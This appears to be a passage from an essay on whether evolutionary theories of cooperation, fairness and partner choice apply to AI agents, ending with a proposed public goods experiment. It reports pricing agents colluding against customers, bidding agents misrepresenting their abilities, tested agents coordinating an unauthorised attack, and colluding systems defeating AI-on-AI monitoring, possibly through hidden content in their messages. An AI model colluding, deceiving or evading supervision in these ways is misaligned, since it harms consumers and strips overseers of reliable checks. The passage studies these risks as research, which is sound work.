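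Competition might lead AI agents to dislike getting less than others, even if no one designs them to. In *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, Hetzer and Sornette (2013) simulated agents that competed for limited resources. The agents evolved this dislike, called disadvantageous inequity aversion, and it led to costly punishment. The simulation was meant to explain human behavior, and it would apply to AI agents only if their payoffs determined which of them users and developers kept.

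### Whether an agent can leave

Brosnan hypothesizes that how strongly an animal should object to a smaller share depends on what it would lose by leaving. A shopping agent can compare hundreds of sellers in seconds, so even a slightly unfair offer may be worth turning down. Hammond and colleagues worry that assistants could make switching too easy, for example by moving so many customers' deposits at once that they cause a run on a bank.

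But AI agents often can't choose their partners. An agent in a team assembled by a company cannot leave, and its user may have only one landlord or insurer. Leaving also protects an agent less if a cheat can return under a new name, which is easy for software that can be copied with little effort. A replacement partner may also behave the same way if it runs on the same base model. Partner choice among AI agents would therefore depend on lasting identities and on models that differ from one another, neither of which the animals in Brosnan's account had to arrange.

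### When cooperation harms other people

Cooperation within a group can harm those outside it, as Turkana raids harm neighbouring peoples. Agents might favour others from the same developer, much as the herders whom Handley and Mathew interviewed favoured their own people, or they might favour other agents over humans. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems may come to deal more with one another because they respond faster, cost less or are biased towards each other. In one harmless case, bots meant to improve discussions in an online forum talked among themselves and sidelined the human members.

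Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems "collusion". Two fuel stations that keep their prices high are cooperating, since each gives up sales it could win by undercutting the other, but drivers pay more as a result. In 2017, many German stations began using programs that adjust prices automatically. One study found that adopting them raised margins over the wholesale price by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, that would add €1.40 to the price of 50 litres. Hammond and colleagues cite this study as strong evidence that the programs learned to collude, although margins alone cannot show how they did it.

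These programs were much simpler than language models. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tian in which a language model wrote strategic guidance for two agents, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices. They also cite a study by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities, much as McNally and Jackson's model of deception would predict. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents being tested had coordinated on an attack that nobody had authorised.

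Cooperation between agents could also defeat attempts to supervise them. Several proposals for making AI safe rely on one system checking another, which fails if the two cooperate. Monitoring alone does not solve this, because the logs that let a group identify free riders would also let colluding sellers see which of them had cut its price. Hammond and colleagues list a few countermeasures, such as rewording the messages between agents to destroy hidden content, or making agents learn separately. Researchers have tried most of these only in simple settings. Vallinder and Hughes call it a crucial open question how to make agents that cooperate when this benefits society but refuse to collude against people.

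### Designed norms and evolved norms

All of this assumes that theories of evolution are a useful guide to AI. *The Selfish Machine* (2025), by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, compares AI development to domestication instead. In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned about "evolvable AI". They distinguished breeding, in which people choose the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystems in which selection arises without human control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers' current techniques are breeding, because people define the benchmarks and decide what gets copied. His short answer in *What Does AI Want?* is that AI wants "nothing much".

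If he is right, developers will set agents' norms through design and training, and theories about competing tribes will mislead more than they help. Abels and colleagues found that explicit instructions strongly affected the models they tested, which supports this view. Human norms can also arise without blind selection, as Smith argued from the case of Alanya.

But selection can also produce behaviour that the breeder does not want. Pilgrim and colleagues chose every rule of the market that ruined their agents' arithmetic. The agents did not know those rules, so selection can evidently have this effect even on agents that do not want anything. A breeder who checked the answers would change the rules, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that nobody checks the answers in some kinds of work.

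In the domestication analogy, AI agents also have many breeders. One company trains the model, other companies and users write the instructions, and, according to Hammond and colleagues, developers test their systems in isolation. The domestication view is convincing about where an agent's first norms come from, but less so about norms between agents with different owners, which could develop without anyone choosing them. Boudry and Friederich themselves accept that superintelligent AIs that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger, so much of the disagreement is about how much control people will keep.

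### An experiment that could tell

Researchers could test the two views with populations of ten groups of ten agents, all running on the same base model and playing a repeated public goods game. Half the populations would start with a designed norm, such as contributing as long as most others do, and the agents in the rest would write their own. In some populations, copies of the richest group's instructions would regularly replace the poorest group's. In others, a lottery would decide which group to copy and which to replace, as in Pilgrim's neutral condition.

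If design is what matters, the norm that agents start with should predict how they behave at the end, however groups replace one another. If competition between groups matters, contributing should become more common when the richest groups spread than when the lottery decides which groups spread. If contributing rises equally in both cases, the cause is probably the way the model rewrites instructions. Researchers could then replace the base model halfway through to see which norms survive. They would need more than the five populations per condition that Vallinder and Hughes used, because outcomes varied a lot between runs.

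A second version would keep the agents' payoffs the same but have the group's gains come at the expense of simulated customers, and the agents would be told this. If contributing spread just as easily, competition would be selecting for collusion as readily as cooperation, and the models' training would not be preventing it.

Researchers could use the same populations to test inequity aversion by varying whether agents can see one another's earnings and whether they can change partners. By Brosnan's reasoning, instructions to object to a smaller share should spread where agents can do both and die out where they cannot change partners. If such instructions are equally common in all conditions, the agents are probably repeating what people have written about fairness.
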